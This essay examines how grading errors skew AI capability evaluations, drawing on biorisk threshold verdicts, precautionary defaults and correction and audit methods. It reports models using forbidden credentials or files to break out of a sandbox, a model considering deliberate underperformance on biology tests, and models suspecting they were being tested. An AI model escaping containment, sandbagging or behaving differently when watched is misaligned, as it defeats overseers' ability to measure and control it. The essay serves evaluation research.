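The strongest piece of evidence that the model might have reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from disease. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to write a plan. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

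There were only six teams. All of them used the model, so the result can't show how the generalists would have done without it. Nobody carried out the plans, and they might have looked worse once somebody tried them, as the AI research ideas that Si and colleagues tested did. If so, the graders' marks overstated the model's ability.

Graders could also have underrated the novelty of the model's ideas. Anthropic reports that the model reliably recombined published knowledge but "rarely produced approaches reviewers considered genuinely novel". When the model did go beyond published work, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. A participant without enough expertise could have rejected a good idea, and Anthropic could not test whether any of the biological designs would work.

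Other evidence that the model falls short of CB-2 is harder to explain as false rejection. The model went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them, and reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw overly optimistic timelines and designs. These reviewers had found specific faults rather than rejecting work they didn't understand. The threshold also requires only that a model can replace a leading specialist, not surpass all of them. Another leading specialist should be able to recognize work at that level, if assessors can recruit one.

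Anthropic has since reached the same verdict on other models. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 and not CB-2. In September, it came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that assessment, experts generally thought that the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps. None of them rated it a world-leading expert.

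The commentary adds that hard-to-catch mistakes counted against Mythos 5.1. If graders missed some of them, even a "not crossed" verdict can rest on grades that were too generous.

An outside post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the verdict depends heavily on subjective grading, perhaps by fewer than ten experts, with only three for the chemical part. It also reports no sign that any third party had checked the claims. More experts would reduce the influence of one unusual grader, but they could still share a blind spot.

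On this argument, we would expect a run of "not crossed" verdicts if graders kept failing to recognize good work, but we would see the same verdicts if the models really were below the threshold. The verdicts may also not be comparable over time, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

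### When one missing part is enough

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another online post, argues that assessors need evidence that a model can help with nearly the whole process to say it has crossed the CB-2 threshold, but need only point to one missing or uncertain part to say it hasn't. They can't ethically test the whole process, so some part will always be uncertain.

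Grading errors make this worse. Suppose a threshold has five parts, and graders accept 30% of wrong work and reject 10% of right work on each part. If a model can do all five parts, it passes them all with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so assessors wrongly clear it 41% of the time. If it can do only four, it passes all five with a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.3, so assessors raise a false alarm about 20% of the time.

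These graders are three times as likely to accept wrong work as to reject right work on any one part. But the overall assessment is twice as likely to be wrong for a model that has just reached the threshold as for a model that is one part short. With ten parts, the error rates would be about 65% for the model at the threshold and 12% for the model one part short.

The calculation assumes that verdicts on the parts are independent and that a single failure decides the overall verdict. Anthropic weighs its evidence as a whole, so the calculation doesn't describe its decisions. But it shows that if graders lean towards acceptance, false reassurance can be the larger risk even before any model is far more capable than they are.

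### When doubt counts as danger

Developers can counter this tendency by treating a model as dangerous until they have good evidence that it isn't. In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

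In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the next level up, in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it as the company's first model at that level, so by OpenAI's own later judgement the precaution was not a false alarm. No comparable later finding shows whether the caution was necessary for the other two models.

Anthropic has used the same approach for the lower of its two levels. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "a precautionary and provisional action". By June 2026, Anthropic would give a model as strong as Mythos 5 a CB-1 classification "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

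With this kind of default, graders' limits lead to false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 have crossed a threshold. Graders get some cases right and record the rest as "can't tell". The table shows what happens to these cases under each default.

| Share of cases graders can settle | False alarms if doubt counts as danger | False reassurances if doubt counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
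| 90% | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | 64 | 16 |

If graders can settle fewer cases as models pull ahead of them, a developer that treats unsettled cases as dangerous will raise more false alarms rather than drift towards false reassurance. Its rule for unsettled cases determines the direction of the error, much as a grader's expectations do when she can't follow a proof.

The rule helps only when graders know that they can't tell. An expert who confidently marks a good answer wrong reports a failure, not doubt, so the rule never applies. Dunning's logic students who were confident but mistaken would not have invoked a precautionary default.

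Developers also don't apply the rule everywhere. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 but concluded that it had not. The company then acted more cautiously than that conclusion implied, releasing Fable 5 with new filters that restrict advanced biology research. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that such protections are discretionary, since no prior commitment requires them. The post proposes intermediate levels that would trigger safeguards on partial evidence, such as how much time a model saves or how much correction its work needs.

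Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has a related weakness. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the automated tests, so the company no longer bases its verdict on those tests. It now relies most on staff experience, and also on measures of how fast its AI is improving. Staff experience suggests that Mythos 5 is not close to replacing the company's researchers. But if the argument about the capability gap is right, the improvement in models that made the tests less useful also makes staff judgement less reliable.

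Doubt may also have less effect on whether a company proceeds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. On his reading, an inconclusive safety assessment would no longer oblige the company to stop.

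### False reassurance without a grading error

A low score can also mislead because the model never produced its best work. Suppose a model could solve 80 of 100 tasks. Weak prompting cuts this to 60, and the model deliberately fails another 10, which leaves 50 right answers. Graders reject 20 of those and accept 10 of the 50 wrong answers, so the score is 40. The assessment understates the model's ability by 40 points, but grading accounts for only 10 of them, because a perfect grader would have given the model 50.

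The review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment suggests that one automated biology task may have tested the model too weakly. The model had two hours of computer time and a million tokens, worth about $50. Human participants had two to three hours, and the review estimates that their resources were worth 2 to 10 times as much as the model's. It recommends that Anthropic give the model more computing power or show how its score changes with more. A program scores this task, so expert graders would not be the cause of a score that is too low.

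Anthropic also noticed signs of deliberate underperformance. It ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. On a small fraction of the tasks, this version still considered refusing or doing worse than it could. The company doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

People who assess AI hacking ability can avoid much of the grading problem because they can check whether an attack works and whether a reported bug exists. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability. The shift from false alarm to false reassurance is therefore more plausible in biology than in cybersecurity.

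Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos 5.2 looked for 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. It found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. A test on known vulnerabilities can't measure how well a model finds new ones. But a security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. In this field, people can recognize a discovery that others missed without judging how original it looks.

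Graders can also score some propensity tests by outcome. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Whether a model used a forbidden file is a recorded fact, so a persuasive explanation from the model shouldn't change the result.

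However, Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 stayed inside the sandbox partly because it suspected a test, the 3.1% could be accurate and still give false reassurance.

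## How can assessors find out which way their grading errs?

An assessor who knows a grader's two error rates can work backwards from the graded score to the true success rate. Solving the score formula for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical tests:

*p* = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *r*)

Suppose a model scores 0.55 with a grader who accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. Its true success rate is 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42, so the score is about 13 percentage points too high.

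To measure the error rates, assessors need outputs they already know to be right or wrong, and these are likely to be easier than the outputs in the real test. In *Variation in Verification*, AI graders rejected more right answers on harder problems. If this grader rejects 40% of right outputs on the real test, the true success rate is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. The score is then 28 points too low, and an assessor who relied on the rejection rate from the easier items would lower it further.

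Finding the direction of the bias takes less information than finding its size. If the grader does better than chance, the graded score and the true success rate lie on the same side of the balance point. With *a* at 0.30, a score of 0.55 is too low whenever the false rejection rate is above about 25%, so the assessor doesn't need to know whether that rate is 30% or 40%.

### Borrowed error rates

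Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the model's accuracy on the test differs from its accuracy on the outputs used to measure the grader's error rates, but only if those error rates are the same in both sets.

Using one model's error rates to correct another's score can make a comparison worse. In Fiedler's biology test, where Mistral Large had wrongly ranked Gemma below Qwen, correcting both scores with one set of error rates widened the apparent gap from about 13 points to 33. Using separate rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but with an uncertainty interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends that assessors report both error rates for each model and make weaker claims when the rates differ.

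Researchers sometimes still have to use error rates measured on different data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on 164 pairs of comments and used them to correct its results on a set of 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the judge made errors at the same rate on such pairs. They called this "a plausible but untested assumption".

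*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that lets the error rates differ between groups of outputs. An assessor who knows only that *r* is between 10% and 40% could also report a range for the true success rate, here 0.42 to 0.83, instead of a single corrected figure.

### How many expert verdicts an AI judge can save

Even when the error rates carry over, assessors need many checked outputs to measure them. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a margin of about 10 points either way if *r* is 0.10, and about 27 points if it is 0.40.

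An AI judge can at most halve this work if it is no better than the model it grades. Assessors can have experts check a small random sample of outputs, and have the judge grade both that sample and a much larger set. They then average the judge's verdicts on the larger set and subtract its average bias on the sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such methods reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers are, *ρ*² is at most one half, so an assessment that would need 1,000 expert verdicts without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, however many outputs the judge grades.

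In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller than that and exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit applies to human graders who are less accurate than the model, but not when judging a task is much easier than doing it.

Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement with experts doesn't guarantee an accurate score. A judge that agrees with experts on 90% of outputs can still put a score 10 points too high or too low if all its errors go the same way. If a judge marks yes/no questions by its own answers, and the models it grades get right everything it does and more, it can even rank those models in reverse order, because it marks each additional right answer as wrong.

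### Planted solutions and old verdicts

Assessors can measure how often graders wrongly reject harder work by planting solutions they know are correct among the model's outputs. For example, a mathematician could supply a proof she has checked but not published, and an engineer could supply a design that already works in a factory. The graders must not know the answers or which outputs are planted. Assessors can also plant flawed versions to measure false acceptance.

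A small number of planted solutions gives only a rough estimate. If graders reject 16 of 40 correct ones, the false rejection rate is probably between 25% and 55%. For the model that scored 0.55, the bias changes direction at a false rejection rate of about 25%, so 40 planted solutions would barely be enough to show which way the grading errs.

Planted problems must be ones that a person has already solved, so this method can't test how graders treat work that no person could have produced. Human authors also write for human readers, so graders may find a colleague's unfamiliar proof easier to follow than a model's.

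Assessors can also keep the model's outputs and check the graders' verdicts once the results are known. This can expose a mistake that every expert made at the time. But people mostly try out the work that graders approved. Suppose graders pass 60 of 100 research plans, and a laboratory carries out those 60 and finds that 18 fail. Those 18 are false acceptances, but the laboratory still doesn't know how many of the 40 rejected plans would have worked. To find out, it would have to try a random sample of them too, which is expensive in a laboratory and would be unethical in a hospital if doctors believed the treatment was harmful.

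Forecasts avoid this problem because their outcomes don't depend on what the graders thought. But by the time the result is known, assessors may be testing a newer model on which the graders make different errors.

### Auditing what graders passed and what they failed

An audit is usually faster. Experts with more time or better tools recheck separate random samples of the accepted and rejected outputs. Auditors who check only one group can find only one kind of error, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The table shows what 1,000 outputs would contain if the score were 0.55 and the false acceptance rate were 0.30.

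| | If *r* = 0.10 | If *r* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Wrong outputs among the 550 accepted | 175 (32%) | 50 (9%) |
| Right outputs among the 450 rejected | 42 (9%) | 333 (74%) |

If auditors recheck 50 outputs from each group, they should find about 16 false acceptances and 5 false rejections when *r* is 0.10, but about 5 false acceptances and 37 false rejections when *r* is 0.40. So 100 careful rechecks would show which way the grading is biased, even if nobody had measured the error rates first.

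The auditors must be able to see what the graders missed. If they recognized only a tenth of the 37 good outputs, they would conclude that the score was slightly too high when it was 28 points too low. They need evidence that the graders lacked, such as an experimental result or a formal proof.

### Graders of rising skill

Assessors can look for blind spots by giving the same outputs to graders of different ability. Suppose students reject 45% of a set of correct outputs, researchers reject 30%, and leading specialists reject 20%. The rate is still falling at the highest skill level, so a grader better than the specialists would probably reject even fewer.

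However, assessors can read the trend this way only if they know which outputs are right. Otherwise, they see only that specialists pass more outputs than students do, which may be because the specialists are more lenient. If no grader is as capable as the model, the method also cannot show what such a grader would decide. Greater skill may not reduce both errors either. Among Kong and colleagues' AI graders, the better provers tended to accept fewer valid proofs.

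Stronger AI graders may also react more to information that should not affect their verdict. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested AI judges that decided whether entries in two databases referred to the same thing. Changing a visible label moved the judges' scores by more than two points in 53–99% of pairs, and under one set of instructions the effect grew from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers don't take this as proof that stronger judges are more biased, because those judges may be better at noticing wrong labels. To be safe, assessors who compare graders should hide the model's name and any earlier verdicts.

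### Answers that cannot all be right

Consistency checks can expose errors even if nobody knows the right answer. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Fluri and colleagues, who use a similar example, point out that such a check doesn't reveal which one.

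They applied the same idea to the chess engine Leela. Rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of the rotated and mirrored boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures across their checks by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

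Assessors can prove that a score is too high by checking whether the model's answers are consistent. Suppose they ask a model 100 yes/no questions and also the opposite of each, and it answers "yes" to both in 12 cases. At least 12 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its true success rate is at most 94%. If graders passed 99% of the answers, the score is at least 5 points too high.

These checks can't prove that a score is too low, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites a study that found little or no correlation between how consistently models answered reworded questions and how accurate they were.

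Assessors can check the grader's consistency too. If she passes a proof but fails the same proof in different notation, one of her verdicts is wrong. But unless the assessors know whether the proof is valid, they can't tell whether she wrongly accepted it or wrongly rejected it.

### What solved tasks reveal

When several models get nearly full marks, their scores no longer show which is the most capable, but how they solved the tasks might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether AI judges could predict a model's ability on hard tasks by reading only its correct solutions to easier ones. A judge saw two correct solutions to the same task and chose the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. The researchers compared each new model with models from the previous six months in this way, then converted the judges' choices into a capability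 estimate.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had an average squared error of 0.26. The error was 1.37 for a baseline that treated every new model as equal to the average earlier one, and 1.01 when a judge scored one solution at a time.

Pairwise judging's advantage over the baseline shrank when the researchers defined saturated tasks more strictly. In the main test, a task counted as saturated only if the three strongest earlier models solved it. The table gives pairwise judging's error as a share of the baseline's, so 1 means no improvement.

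| Field | Three strongest earlier models solve it | Eight strongest solve it | All earlier and new models solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.33 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| All four | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The stricter definitions leave out tasks that weaker models fail, where strong and weak solutions may be easiest to tell apart. They also change the set of hard tasks that the judges have to predict, so the columns don't measure exactly the same thing.

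Judges from late 2024 greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their estimates for five such models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. For comparison, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-0528 are about 2.2 units apart on the same scale. The direction of this error fits the argument about the capability gap, but in the main test the error did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the earlier ones. In science, the judges did worse as the time between the earlier models and the new ones increased, but this was equally true when they placed older models. A change in how models work therefore seems to have mattered more than how far ahead they were.

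Pairwise judging doesn't measure either grading error. But if the tasks a model has solved suggest that it is highly capable, and experts give it low marks on harder work, assessors have a reason to recheck the outputs the experts rejected.

### AI graders and AI critics

A stronger AI grader narrows the capability gap, but it may share the mistakes of the model it grades, and so may a panel of AI judges. The methods in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) for adjusting for shared errors need about 100 trusted labels, so assessors still have to find some outputs they know to be right or wrong.

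An AI critic could instead point out possible flaws and leave the verdict to a person. This helps if she can check each objection, but otherwise the critic may only replace one kind of error with the other. Suppose she accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. Among the outputs she would have passed, a critic then finds a flaw in 60% of the wrong ones and raises a convincing false objection to 20% of the right ones. If she believes every objection, false acceptance falls to 12% and false rejection rises to 28%. The two rates still add up to 40%, but the balance point drops from 0.75 to 0.30, so the score of a model that is right half the time would go from too high to too low.

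Instructions meant to make AI judges stricter can cause a similar problem. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which the better one was plain and the worse one had citations. Telling judges to ignore presentation made them less likely to prefer the worse answer, but some began to call ties instead of choosing the better one. Under the strictest instructions, Claude's rate of choosing the better answer fell by 89 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 98. Assessors who change a grader's instructions should therefore measure both errors again.

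### An experiment that would test the argument

A direct test would use human graders of known skill and models that are more capable than them by varying amounts. The researchers would need tasks whose answers they could establish independently of the graders. For example, they could run programs on hidden inputs or use forecasting questions whose outcomes the graders don't know. The graders would see only the model's solution and explanation.

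The researchers would first have graders and models solve separate tasks of the same kind, to put both on one scale of ability. They would also vary task difficulty separately from model strength. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether graders rejected more right answers because the model was stronger or because the tasks were harder. Some tasks should be solvable only by the strongest model. *Variation in Verification* left such tasks out of its comparison of solvers.

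Each combination of grader group, model and difficulty should contain equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so that the researchers can measure both error rates with equal precision. They could then use the bias formula to work out the score at any true success rate. Three groups of graders, three models and two levels of difficulty make 18 combinations. With 200 right and 200 wrong outputs in each, the researchers would need 7,200 verdicts and could measure each error rate to within about 7 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if each grader marks many outputs. At half an hour per verdict, this would take 3,600 hours, which is realistic, since the 43 researchers in Si and colleagues' study spent about 4,400 hours carrying out research ideas.

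A random half of the graders should solve each problem before marking it, to test whether committing to an answer leads people to reject better ones. Researchers should tell some graders which model wrote the output, to test whether they defer to a model with a good record. All graders should be able to answer "can't tell", and researchers should report those answers separately instead of counting them as rejections.

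If the argument is right, false rejection should rise proportionally faster than false acceptance as the models pull further ahead on the same tasks. If people instead grade like the AI graders in *Variation in Verification*, false acceptance will rise and false rejection will stay about the same.

The results might not apply to biology, where experts grade plans that nobody has carried out. In a second experiment, experts could grade harmless plans, such as ways to protect a crop from disease. Researchers could then test a random sample of the plans in the field, including some that the experts had rejected.
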